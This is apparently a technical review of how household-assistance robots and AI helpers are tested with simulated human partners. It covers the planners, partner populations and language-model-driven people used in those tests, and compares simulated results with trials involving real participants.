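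The best result in Milli and Dragan's ranking comes from a person who teaches, paired with a robot that expects teaching. Tests with the planner can't identify a helper that achieves this, because Alice never teaches. Such a helper would look worse in these tests than a literal one, since it would keep reading meaning into the order in which Alice happens to fetch things.

### Giving the planner something to say

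Speech is the obvious way to let a simulated person explain what it wants. For their tests in VirtualHome, Ying and colleagues modified the planner from Watch-And-Help so that it asks for help by naming a randomly chosen part of its goal and answers the helper's questions.

The GOMA helper speaks only when a message seems likely to change somebody's plan. It estimates what the person would do with and without a piece of information, measures the difference between the two plans using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and subtracts a fixed penalty for speaking. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

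Suppose the person is equally likely to look for a plate in any of four places, and GOMA can tell them that it is on the coffee table. After hearing this, the person would go straight there. The divergence is ln(1 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.39. If the penalty for speaking is 0.5, the message has a value of 0.89 and GOMA sends it. If the person doesn't need any juice, telling them where it is wouldn't change their plan, so that message has a value of −0.5 and GOMA doesn't send it. GOMA uses the same rule to decide whether to ask a question, based on how much the answer would change its own plan.

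Ying and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios three times each. With GOMA as the helper, the pair needed 20.08 steps on average, a speedup of 55.8%. GOMA did significantly better than the three other helpers: a silent one, one that announced the locations of random objects, and CoELA, which uses a language model. CoELA mostly reported on its own search. When the simulated person asked for a fork, for example, it later announced that it had found one, but it didn't mention the things it had seen that the person was looking for. The random announcer sent 5.41 messages per episode. Most were useless, but a few happened to help, and it did slightly better than the silent helper.

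Twelve people then took the planner's place and exchanged typed messages with the helpers. Each person did one task alone and one with each of the four helpers, for a total of 60 trials. GOMA again produced the largest speedup and received the best ratings. But the random announcer was now no better than the silent helper, because people started ignoring it after too many irrelevant messages.

The planner had made this helper look more useful than it was to people. The opposite happened with the random-goal helper in Watch-And-Help, so a simulated person can either overstate or understate a helper's usefulness. The evidence is weak because there were only 12 trials per helper and the advantage was small to begin with. Participants' ratings support the explanation, though, since they reported that the random announcer talked more than necessary.

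People also judged the helpers by what the helpers said. GOMA and CoELA inferred the goal by the same method, but participants thought that only GOMA understood what they wanted. A person who thinks a helper has misunderstood may explain the goal again or stop relying on the helper. The scripted planner can do neither.

The script also leaves out the choice of what to say. If Alice wants plates and forks and names one at random, she will ask for plates half the time. If Bob is wondering whether she wants forks or glasses, that request leaves him at 50/50, just as if she had picked up a plate. A person who knew what Bob was unsure about would ask for the forks.

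People mean more than they literally say. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues give the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the fridge. The listener concludes that some is left, because otherwise the friend would have said they ate it all. Similarly, "could you get the forks?" can suggest that the speaker will get the plates. The planner's scripted request doesn't imply any such division of work. Unless Ying and colleagues changed how the planner picks its subgoals, it may ask Bob for a fork and then fetch the same fork itself.

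Finally, speech is easier in the simulator than it would be in a home. *Show or Tell?* found that when the teacher and the learner see different things, teaching in words suffers more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations are less likely to convey fine distinctions. Characters in VirtualHome are often in different rooms, but Ying and colleagues let them refer to objects by number, so "cabinet 145" can mean only one cabinet. In a real kitchen, "the glass in the cupboard" could mean any of a dozen glasses, and the easiest way to show which one you mean is often to pick it up.

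## When the helper predicts the person with the same planner

To infer a person's goal from their actions, a helper needs some expectation of how people act on each possible goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that, in games where a robot assists a person, what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done in other circumstances. In Watch-And-Help and its sequel, the helper's expectations often come from the same planner that plays the person. This makes the tests partly circular, because a helper can score well just by predicting the planner.

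HP, the planning helper in Watch-And-Help, uses the same planner as Alice. When HP is given her true goal, it also avoids the subgoal she is about to pursue. Puig and colleagues found that this version did best among the helpers that had to search the home for themselves. But they tested HP with people only when it used an inferred goal, and the paper describes avoiding the next subgoal only for the version given the true goal. We therefore don't know how well HP would avoid duplicating the work of a person whose next move it had to predict.

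### How NOPA infers the goal

The circle is tighter in Online Watch-And-Help, where the helper has to infer the goal as it works. There are 661 possible goals: 315 ways to load the dishwasher, 315 ways to stock the fridge, 18 meals, 12 table settings and one set of snacks. NOPA, the helper that Puig and colleagues built for this task, narrows them down in a loop:

1. A neural network compares the home at the start with the home now and proposes 20 goals.
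2. For each proposal, the planner predicts the person's next 15 steps.
3. After each of the person's actions, NOPA checks whether the action is part of each predicted plan. If it isn't, NOPA rejects that proposal.
4. When no proposals are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new goals based on the latest state of the home.

The check is lenient in two ways. The action can come anywhere in the 15 steps, so the person may act in a slightly different order from the plan. The network can also propose the same goal several times with different plans, and NOPA keeps the goal if any of those plans contains the action. If none does, NOPA treats a single unexpected action as proof that the goal is wrong.

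NOPA then decides how to help. For each condition that might be part of the goal, such as a fork on the kitchen table, it calculates

value = p × (person's steps − helper's steps) − helper's steps

where p is the share of the remaining proposals that involve the condition. The bracket counts as zero if the helper would be slower than the person, and a further term discourages moving things unnecessarily. If the condition comes up in a predicted plan, the plan supplies the person's steps. Otherwise NOPA assumes 100. As a result, it mostly leaves to the person whatever the planner predicts they will do soon.

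The planner produced the 6,000 solo episodes that trained NOPA's network. NOPA also uses it to check which proposals to keep and to estimate what the person will do without help. In the main tests, the planner plays the person too. Puig and colleagues found that NOPA was significantly less helpful without the check on proposals, but they measured this with the planner playing the person, which makes the check as accurate as it can be.

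### How a helpful signal can remove the true goal

Suppose a person in the kitchen wants a plate, a fork and a wine glass on the kitchen table. The plate and fork are close by, and the glass is in the living-room cabinet, eight metres away. The planner predicts that the person will move the plate and fork first, which takes up all 15 predicted steps. But the person worries that the helper will bring a water glass, so they fetch the wine glass first to show what they want.

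Of NOPA's 20 proposals, 12 are the true goal, five have a water glass instead of the wine glass, and three are the snack goal of putting a remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table. The remote control is in the same cabinet as the wine glass. When the person sets off towards the cabinet, only the three snack proposals remain, because none of the 17 table-setting plans include that action.

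The table shows how this changes NOPA's priorities if the helper needs 10 steps for the plate or the chips and 20 for the wine glass. It leaves out the term for moving things.

| Condition | Share of proposals before | Value before | Share after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on kitchen table | 0.85 | −10 | 0 | none |
| Wine glass on kitchen table | 0.60 | 28 | 0 | none |
| Chips on coffee table | 0.15 | 3.5 | 1 | 80 |

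Before the signal, the wine glass was the best thing to fetch, but afterwards the helper goes for the chips. The person spends eight steps walking and one opening the cabinet, all of which is consistent with the snack goal. NOPA rejects the last three proposals only when the person takes the glass instead of the remote control. It then asks the network for new proposals, which can include the true goal again. The signal therefore takes effect nine steps late, and the helper may have to put back some chips.

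The damage comes from actions that happen to fit a wrong goal, so a completely pointless detour can do less harm. If the person walks to a window to look out, none of NOPA's 20 proposals explains it, so NOPA rejects them all and draws again from a home in which nothing has changed.

NOPA could avoid ruling out the true goal by allowing for some unexpected behaviour. If it gave such a detour a probability of 0.05 when it isn't in the plan and 0.5 when it is, the probability of the true goal would fall from 0.60 to about 0.26 instead of to 0.

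The benchmark also removes the most common reason for detours, because both characters can see the whole home, so neither opens the wrong cupboard by mistake. In a real kitchen, someone who wants a glass may open three cupboards before finding one. A helper that assumed the person knew where everything was would conclude that they wanted something from the first cupboard. To avoid this mistake, the helper would have to infer what the person believes as well as what they want.

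### The trial with ten people

Puig and colleagues also tested NOPA with ten people who had never used the system. They ran 40 trials on ten of the test tasks, presumably one trial per task in each of four conditions. Participants worked either alone or with one of three helpers, without knowing which. The helpers were a planning helper that pursued the network's single most likely goal, a helper that pursued a random goal, and NOPA.

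The three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the planner. NOPA's performance did not differ significantly between the two (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40).

As in Watch-And-Help, differences in people's own speed can distort the speedup, and here each task had only one solo run instead of two. If the person working alone needs 15% more steps than average and the person working with NOPA needs 15% fewer, a true speedup of 1 is measured as 1.71. If the person working alone is the faster one by the same percentages, it is measured as 0.48.

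A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence of a match, and this study was a third the size of the one in Watch-And-Help. The gap between people and the planner was about 0.28 standard deviations of the differences between tasks, with a 95% interval of ±0.72 around that estimate. A study with ten tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about one standard deviation. If the true gap were 0.43, the size of the significant gap for the random-goal helper in Watch-And-Help, this study would detect it less than a quarter of the time. The paper reports no significance test for the other two helpers, so we can't tell whether people again did better than the planner with a random-goal helper.

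Still, the trial gives some reason to think that the shared planner matters less than it might seem. The helper that pursued the network's top guess never checked that guess against the planner's predictions. If people's habits had regularly caused NOPA to reject the true goal, NOPA should have lost its lead over this helper, but it stayed ahead. A plausible explanation is that NOPA replaces its proposals at least every 15 steps and the network uses only what has changed in the home, not the order of the person's actions.

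However, unlike that helper, NOPA also weighs several possible goals before it acts. This advantage could hide some harm from the planner's wrong predictions. Testing NOPA with and without the check would have separated the two effects, but Puig and colleagues made that comparison only with the planner playing the person.

### Inference with a wrong model of the person

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about how much an error in the model of a person distorts the reward that a program infers from that person's behaviour.

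When actions can vary continuously, even an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the model can lead the program to infer a badly wrong reward. But the proof requires inventing a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which real people are unlikely to do.

The encouraging result puts a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between person and model

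Here the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and c is a positive constant from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the assumption is that if raising a reward makes one option less attractive than another, raising it further never reverses that. When the assumption holds, halving the divergence between the model and the person halves the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues checked this with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the model of the player became more realistic, the program's estimate of where the player was trying to land steadily improved. However, the player in this test was also a program, trained to imitate the ten people.

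The encouraging result comes with a condition that NOPA's check violates. The divergence is small only if the model gives some probability to everything the person actually does. Suppose a person does something unplanned 5% of the time. If the model expects this 1% of the time, the divergence is

0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.04

If the model assigns zero probability to an action the person takes, the divergence is infinite and the limit is useless. The theorem doesn't directly cover NOPA, which chooses among fixed goals and keeps drawing new ones. But it shows why treating unexpected actions as impossible is risky.

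*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined and measure the distance between rewards in a misleading way. Two rewards can be numerically close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on those rankings, they prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a good inference, however small the error in the model.

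Somebody who very slightly prefers wine glasses behaves almost identically to somebody who very slightly prefers water glasses, so a tiny error in the model of the person can reverse the inferred preference. Some errors are harmless. A standard model that assumes noisy choices still recovers the right ranking if its noise level is wrong. But if its discount rate for later rewards is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

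These proofs allow a very wide range of rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the range might avoid some of the problems. Online Watch-And-Help restricts it to 661 goals, most of which soon lead to visibly different behaviour. A helper with a wrong model is therefore much safer in the benchmark than in a real home, where people's preferences can differ by small amounts.

Making the planner more like a person may not solve the problem, because Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Their counterexample uses nine observations, which we can recast as household chores. In the three observations of people loading the dishwasher, two open it first and one picks up a plate. In the six of people setting the table, two pick up a plate and four walk to the table.

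One model predicts exactly these frequencies. It predicts that a third of the people in each group pick up a plate, so it gives the two chores equal probability after somebody does. Another model wrongly predicts that two-thirds of the table-setters start with a plate. It therefore gives setting the table a probability of two-thirds, which happens to be correct for these data. The model that predicts actions better infers the chore less accurately here because both models treat the chores as equally common, when setting the table was twice as common as the other chore. A more realistic Alice would therefore not guarantee that NOPA infers goals better.

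Researchers still often specify by hand how people will act. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) presents a robot that chooses actions so that the person's next move reveals more about their goal. This could help with people who don't deliberately show the robot what they want. But the method relies on a hand-specified policy for each goal, and the paper leaves robustness to wrong assumptions about human behaviour for future work.

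### MindZero and the language-model judge

MindZero, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, partly avoids this circularity. It trains a small language model to list possible goals with probabilities, without showing it the true goals. The reward is higher when the model's guesses are plausible and make the observed actions likely, and it includes a bonus for spreading probability over several guesses. In the household tasks, a larger language model estimates how likely the actions are under each guess, so MindZero, unlike NOPA, doesn't use the planner to predict what a person with a given goal would do.

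The planner still generated the 20 household episodes used for training, and it plays the person in the 16 test episodes from Online Watch-And-Help. The helper also chooses its actions with NOPA's planning method once MindZero has inferred the possible goals.

Twelve students from Johns Hopkins University also took part, doing four household tasks either alone or with a helper that inferred their goal using MindZero, Qwen3-4B or Gemini-3-Flash. Zhang and colleagues trained this version of MindZero from Qwen3-4B, a small model. Gemini-3-Flash is a large commercial model from Google.

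| Model inferring the goal | Speedup with the planner, 16 tasks | Speedup with people, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without MindZero training | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| MindZero | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

The results with people are close to those with the planner, but the two columns cover different sets of tasks. MindZero's speedups with people ranged from 8% to 38%. Its standard error of 6.3 points matches the variation between the four task averages, which gives a 95% interval from about 0% to 40%. The strongest evidence is that MindZero sped people up on all four tasks, while the model without this training slowed them down on two.

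MindZero did slightly better than Gemini-3-Flash when helping the planner and slightly worse when helping people. We would expect this if MindZero had learned some of the planner's habits in training, since Gemini-3-Flash had no such training. But the difference with people was not significant (p = .24), and with four tasks the reversal could easily be due to chance.

The circularity is much clearer in another of the team's tests, in which a simulated person on a grid brings two coloured objects together. There, a planner does judge how likely actions are during training. MindZero's instructions also include the rule that the person always picks up the nearer object first. Zhang and colleagues programmed the simulated person to follow that rule, and the untrained models got no such hint. MindZero achieved a speedup of up to 24.5%, and Gemini-3-Flash none. No real people took part in the grid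 test, so nobody knows how much of that lead would remain with a person who sometimes starts with the farther object.

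## Training and testing with several different partners

To keep a helper from depending on one planner's quirks, researchers often train it with a partner population, a set of partners with different habits. Large populations are easy to create when the partners are programs. But if none of the programs adapts to the helper, the helper never trains with a partner that does, so it isn't obvious that variety brings it closer to being ready for people.

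### A partner learned from human play

The early evidence comes from a version of the cooking game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues simplified for research. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points, as many times as they can. The team used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of agent for each of five kitchens. One practised with copies of itself (self-play), another in a population of three agents that learned together, and the third with a program that imitated people.

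The imitators learned from about 16 recorded games per kitchen, each played by two people. The team split the recordings in half and trained an imitator on each half. The agent practised with one imitator and was tested with the other.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitator scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the agent from the population (p < .01). Training in a population of three had therefore not solved the problem, because its members had learned to cook with one another and people cook differently.

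These results exclude 41 games. Some were broken, and in many, people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect these players were trying to find out what would break the agent. With the 41 games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). People who live with a household robot will probably test it the same way, at least at first.

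The agents' performance also differed less with people than with the test imitator. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn how to get good results from a rigid agent, which the imitator can't do. The imitator therefore made rigid agents look worse than they were with people, much as Alice did with the random-goal helper.

Training partners on human data doesn't guarantee realistic variety either. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared partners trained to imitate people with the original human recordings, measuring how much of the cooking and delivering each player did. The imitators didn't cover the full range of human play, so the paper warns that tests with them can't give a comprehensive comparison of helpers.

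### Two objects and ten partners

Puig and colleagues tried partner populations on a household chore in Habitat 3.0, the simulator on which researchers later built the larger benchmark *PARTNR* (2024). A robot and a simulated person have to move two objects to new places in a house the robot hasn't seen. The robot knows where both objects are and where they should go. It can sense where the person is, but it doesn't know which object the person intends to move.

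The scripted partners differ only in how much of the chore they do. Some move one particular object, some move both, and some stand still. The team trained a separate robot with each of six populations:

- one scripted partner, who always moves the same object
- two scripted partners, one for each object
- three scripted partners, adding one who moves both objects
- four scripted partners, adding one who does nothing
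- one learned partner, trained together with the robot
- eight learned partners, which started training from different random settings.

They then tested every robot with the same ten partners, six learned and four scripted. Relative efficiency is the number of steps the simulated person needs alone, as a percentage of the number the pair needs. A relative efficiency of 134% is the same as a speedup of 0.34.

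| Training partners | Success with training partners | Success with test partners | Efficiency with training partners | Efficiency with test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned | 98.5% | 50.9% ± 39.6 | 159% | 106% ± 34 |
| One scripted | 91.2% | 50.4% ± 39.0 | 152% | 110% ± 35 |
| Two scripted | 66.9% | 70.2% ± 7.0 | 110% | 102% ± 11 |
| Three scripted | 77.8% | 71.8% ± 7.4 | 119% | 102% ± 15 |
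| Four scripted | 72.4% | 71.3% ± 6.5 | 105% | 104% ± 10 |
| Eight learned | 92.2% | 48.5% ± 35.5 | 135% | 100% ± 31 |

The robot that trained with one learned partner succeeded in 98.5% of episodes with that partner but only 50.9% on average with the test partners. This robot learns to move one object and leave the other to its partner. The pair does very well if a new partner goes for the other object, but if both go for the same one, the remaining object stays where it is. This difference between partners was clearest for the robot trained with one scripted partner, which succeeded nearly always with some test partners and almost never with others.

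Adding a second scripted partner in training raises the robot's success with the test partners from 50% to 70%, while adding a third and fourth brings almost no further benefit. This makes sense in a chore with two objects, since two partners are enough to teach the robot that it can't always leave the same object to its partner.

The choice of partners limits what the test can show. Each robot had already met about a third of the test partners in training, and the learned partners tended to concentrate on one object, like some of the scripted ones. The new partners therefore mostly behaved in variations of familiar ways. Puig and colleagues suggest varying other things, such as how fast the partner moves.

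A large population can also contain little variety. Eight learned partners prepared the robot no better than one did, likely because partners that start from different random settings often end up with the same habits, such as always reaching for the bowl when they set the table. Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023) had already found this similarity in an earlier version of the task with two robots, in *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*.

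Szot and colleagues therefore rewarded the partners for behaving differently from one another. They gave each partner a code from 1 to 8 and trained another network to guess the code from what the partner did. Partners received more reward when the network guessed correctly, so each had to develop recognisable habits. When setting the table, a robot trained with this population succeeded in 46% of episodes with unfamiliar partners, compared with 18 to 38% for four other methods. Without the guessing network, success stayed at 77% with the training partners but fell to 23% with unfamiliar ones, so a helper's good results with its training partners are a poor guide to how it will do with others.

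### The trial with thirty people

In the simulated tests, the robot trained with three scripted partners had a success rate of 72%, compared with 51% for the robot trained with a single learned partner. Puig and colleagues tested both robots with 30 people, who controlled the human character with a mouse and keyboard. Each person did ten episodes alone and ten with each robot. The team balanced the order of these conditions because people get faster with practice.

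This design is better for measuring speed than that of the Watch-And-Help trials, because the same people worked both alone and with each robot. It also produced 600 episodes of people working with a robot, far more than Watch-And-Help did.

| | Alone | Robot trained with one learned partner | Robot trained with three scripted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated steps | 1,253 | 937 | 1,015 |
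| Relative efficiency | 100% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects the robot moved | none | 36% | 44% |

People finished every episode, so the robots no longer differed in success. People were significantly faster with either robot than alone (p < .0001), and the robot trained with only one partner was more efficient.

The simulated tests had underestimated this robot because their scripted partners stop once they have finished their own part of the chore and don't take over what the robot leaves undone. If the robot and a scripted partner both go for the cup, neither moves the bowl. A human partner fetches the bowl, so the robot's fixed habit results in a reasonable division of labour.

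Going back for the bowl takes only replanning, so a planner like Alice would probably have rescued many of the failed episodes too. But Puig and colleagues also saw people infer what the robot would do and change their plans, or step aside to let it pass.

The team still concludes that automated tests can indicate how different robots would rank with people, because the robot trained with one partner had the higher relative efficiency both with simulated partners and with people.

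The evidence for this agreement is weak, especially in the simulation. With people, the 78-step difference between the two robots favoured the one trained with one partner, but it was not quite significant (p = .0533). In the simulation, their efficiencies differed by four points (106% and 102%), while the results varied by 34 points for one robot and 15 for the other. If the 34 points are a standard deviation across the ten test partners, the standard error for that robot alone is 34 ÷ √10, or about 11 points. A different choice of ten partners could easily have reversed the order.

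Anyone who had ranked the two robots by simulated success would also have confidently chosen the one that was probably slower with people.

The results in simulation and with people agree more convincingly on how the work was divided. The robot trained with three partners moved 53% of the objects in simulation and 44% with people, compared with 45% and 36% for the other robot. The gap was eight points in both settings, and the two robots' 95% intervals with people don't overlap. But people finished sooner with the other robot, so moving more objects doesn't necessarily make a robot more useful.

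Puig and colleagues acknowledge that their test partners "do not accurately capture the dynamics of human-robot interaction". Their trial shows that a robot can help people without having trained with varied partners.

### Why more partners don't add up to an adaptive one

The usual aim of training with a population is to get the highest average score across its members:

average score = (score with partner 1 + … + score with partner K) ÷ K

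A robot can raise this average by learning to recognise which partner it has and adapting to it. This skill is useful because people differ in their habits. But if none of the partners responds to the robot, the robot cannot learn how its own behaviour changes what a partner does.

Suppose a helper and its partner have to split two jobs, fetching the plates and fetching the glasses. If both go for the same thing, they lose ten steps. The helper can avoid this by waiting three steps to see what the partner does. Half the partners in the population always fetch the plates, and the other half always fetch the glasses.

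| | Cost of going straight for the plates | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Population of fixed partners | 0.5 × 10 = 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Person who lets the helper have the plates nine times in ten | 0.1 × 10 = 1 step | 3 steps or more |

The helper learns to wait when it trains with this population. With the person, the helper would do better to set off at once, because the person would see where it was going and fetch the glasses. The helper could even lose more than three steps by waiting if the person was also waiting to see what it would do. Training with a thousand fixed partners instead of two would still teach the helper to wait if the mix of habits was the same, because its choice would still not affect theirs.

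The robot with one training partner may have done so well with people in Habitat 3.0 partly because it had learned to go for its own object, and people could plan around that. The trial didn't test this explanation, and the two robots differed in other ways.

*PopGen* (2026) trains helpers with partners written as program code, which stays the same throughout training. Such code can still include rules for reacting to a helper, as Alice's does. It matters whether these rules cover the ways people respond, such as giving way, taking over a job or leaving a disputed object until last.

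A comparison from outside household chores suggests that responsive training partners can make a large difference. In *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to carry things together. Robots whose partners learned alongside them succeeded in 77 to 82% of episodes, compared with 56.5% for a robot trained with a scripted partner. The learning methods also differed, so the partner may not explain the whole gap. Carrying is a demanding test of responsiveness, because every move one carrier makes physically affects the other.

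A partner that learns alongside the helper may still not act like a person. The self-play agents in Overcooked trained with partners that learned with them, and they did poorly with people because the two copies had settled on habits of their own.

### Newer populations

Researchers have kept looking for better kinds of variety, mostly in Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchen as well as the partner. They trained six partners across many computer-generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, so that the helper would also practise with clumsy partners. The helper also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step, which partly depends on what the partner does.

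Seventy-three people played with this helper and five other helpers in two kitchens. This helper scored highest, and people rated it the most likely to adapt to them. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically for each one.

Its success probably comes from the varied kitchens or the prediction task rather than from more varied partners. The team measured how differently the members of a population act in the same situation. In both of the kitchens where people played, the new population was less varied than those behind three of the rival helpers, although its members may have varied in more useful ways that this measure misses. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that greater partner diversity often fails to make helpers reliable with unfamiliar partners.

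The choice of partners can matter as much as their number. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, trained a robot with five simulated people and tested it with 625 others. In the hardest version, the five training partners were those who cared most about speed, and the robot did much worse with people who had other preferences. The gap shrank considerably when the training partners came from the whole range of preferences or there were more of them.

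Another approach bases the variety on known human limits. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates partners from research on human perception and movement. These partners behave roughly like real players but don't reproduce all the differences among those players. A planned study is meant to test whether rankings from simulated partners "survive contact with human partners".

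Some researchers have built varied partners for household tasks too. *COOPERA* (2025) and *PACT* (2026) each test a robot over several days with ten simulated people with different personal profiles, and both check the simulated behaviour against that of real people. Such partners can want different things at different times, which makes them less predictable than Alice. However, a partner who wants tea in the morning and a tidy desk in the afternoon is adapting to the robot only if the robot's behaviour helped cause the change.

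*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) comes closer to varying how partners respond. Its simulated person can be set to be more or less helpful and has a changing mood that affects what they say to the robot. The system also worked with 18 real people on household tasks in a mock apartment. A planner partner could vary in a similar way. Some versions could keep to their own plan, some could abandon it at once, and some could change it after a second conflict. A helper would then have to learn how its partner responds to it, as well as which object its partner prefers.

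## Simulated people driven by language models

Scripted partners react to a helper only in ways a programmer thought of. A language model can play the person without hand-written rules. Researchers give the model a written description of who the person is, what they want and what they can see, and it generates the person's next action.

*PARTNR*, from November 2024, uses a language model to choose the simulated person's actions. At each decision, the model receives a text description of the rooms, furniture and objects the character has found so far, plus a record of earlier actions. It picks one action from a fixed list, such as exploring a room or picking up a cup, and ordinary software then moves the character. The model therefore replaces the belief, sampled world and search that together produce Alice's actions.

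### What the model adds

A simulated person driven by a language model can talk. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, from November 2026, an AI assistant sees what the simulated person sees and gives advice. The simulated person can ask for an explanation, doubt the advice or ask for fewer interruptions.

A language model can also keep a persona, a description of one individual that shapes everything the character does. *Interactive Visual Gym* builds 81 personas from three levels each of skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance of interruptions. A language model can also, in principle, infer its partner's goal. If the robot has just picked up a plate, the model may conclude that the robot is laying the table and leave the plates to it.

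Mistakes still come from a script. When the simulated cook reaches a chosen point in a recipe, a separate program takes control and makes the cook skip a step or add the wrong ingredient. The program also sends the model a private message saying that the mistake is there to test the assistant, so that the conversation fits the mistake. The model gets control back once it accepts the assistant's correction. This lets researchers test whether an assistant can remind a person of a forgotten step, which they can't do with Alice because she never forgets anything.

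### A different model is a different person

None of the evidence about how closely Alice resembles people applies to language models, so researchers have to measure the resemblance again, possibly for every model they use. One experiment for *Interactive Visual Gym* used the same assistant across 90 cooking episodes and changed only the model playing the person.

| Model playing the person | Tasks finished on time | Words the person used per episode |
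|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 424 |

When Qwen simulates the person, the assistant looks almost useless, probably because smaller models have trouble following the complicated instructions that define that person.

Unlike Alice's program, the model can also change without the researchers choosing to change it. In a later experiment, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. The same untrained assistant finished 33% of tasks when the older model played the person and 64% when the newer one did, although the two evaluations differed in other ways.

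This matters for training as well as testing. In that experiment, practising with a simulated novice cook raised the assistant's success by 8.9 percentage points when it was evaluated with the older model and by 3.3 points with the newer one. Results varied by several points between runs, so we can't tell whether the assistant had partly learned the habits of one model. Nobody tested the trained assistant with real people.

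### PARTNR with 129 participants

*PARTNR* was the first large test of how robots driven by language models work with real people in simulated homes. Its tasks are instructions such as "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink." Some tasks have steps that must be done in a set order, and some include steps that only the human character can do, such as washing dishes. Both characters know the task, so the robot only has to infer which part its partner will do.

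In the simulated tests, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, played the person, and a second copy controlled the robot. The team also trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the larger one's successful runs. As the robot's planner, the smaller model was 8.6 times as fast as the larger one.

In the human trial, 129 people without special expertise controlled the characters with a keyboard and mouse. They worked alone, in pairs where one person steered the robot, or with a robot controlled by one of the two models. The table also includes speedups, calculated from the average step counts with the Watch-And-Help formula.

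| Who did the task | Success | Steps | Speedup | Robot's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | | |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 0.29 | 59% |
| Person and 70B robot | 91% | 4,268 | −0.29 | 16% |
| Person and 8B robot | 92% | 3,443 | −0.12 | 26% |
| One 70B model | 73% | 2,519 | | |
| 70B model and 70B robot | 73% | 3,295 | −0.24 | about 60% |
| 70B model and 8B robot | 70% | 3,229 | −0.22 | |

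A second person helped, but both robots slowed people down. People needed 40% more steps with the larger model than they did alone, and 13% more with the smaller one. These results are for 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how much a robot with a current model would help.

The results with people are still useful for judging the simulated person. Tests with the language model in the person's place matched them on the most important finding, that both robots slowed their partner down. The speedup for the larger model was −0.24 in simulation and −0.29 with people, which is fairly close.

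The simulated tests overestimated the robot's share of the work nearly fourfold. The robot running the 70B model did about 60% of the subtasks with a simulated partner but 16% with a real person.

### Did people rescue the robots?

*PARTNR* attributes the high success rates with people to their ability to adapt to the robot's mistakes, which the simulated person couldn't do. It reports a 93% success rate for people, compared with 30% for a pair of language models.

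That comparison mixes several differences. The pair that succeeded 30% of the time had to build its picture of the home from camera images and often mistook one piece of furniture for another. Its robot also used learned skills, neural networks for movements such as grasping, which sometimes fail. Success was 57% with learned skills and a perfect picture of the home, and 73% when the skills were ideal too. The 73% is the better figure to compare with the 91% and 92% for people working with the robots.

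People were better at the tasks even without a partner, so adapting to a partner can't explain most of the remaining gap. One person alone succeeded 93% of the time, and one language model alone 73%. Adding a robot changed each figure by at most two points, except that the model's success fell to 70% with the 8B robot. The team had removed any task that people failed in six attempts, which favours people in this comparison.

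Wasted actions are better evidence for the team's explanation. The team counted successful actions that brought the task no closer to completion, such as moving an object nobody needed or repeating something the partner had already done. The share of such actions rose by 300% when language models worked in pairs instead of alone. For people, it rose only from 9% alone to 12% with the 70B robot and 13% with the 8B one. People do seem to have coped better with a clumsy partner, but the evidence for this is how little effort they wasted rather than how often they finished.

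The language model's weakness here is surprising, because inferring a partner's intentions is something it might do better than a script. The two characters needed 2,298 steps when a single model controlled both, and so knew both plans, but 43% more when each had its own model. A language model playing the human may therefore reason poorly about the helper, even though it can do so in principle.

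### A partner who waits

The 8B robot's advantage over the 70B robot was also larger with people than with the simulated partner. It saved 824 steps (19%) with people but only 66 steps (2%) with the simulated partner, and the smaller saving could be noise.

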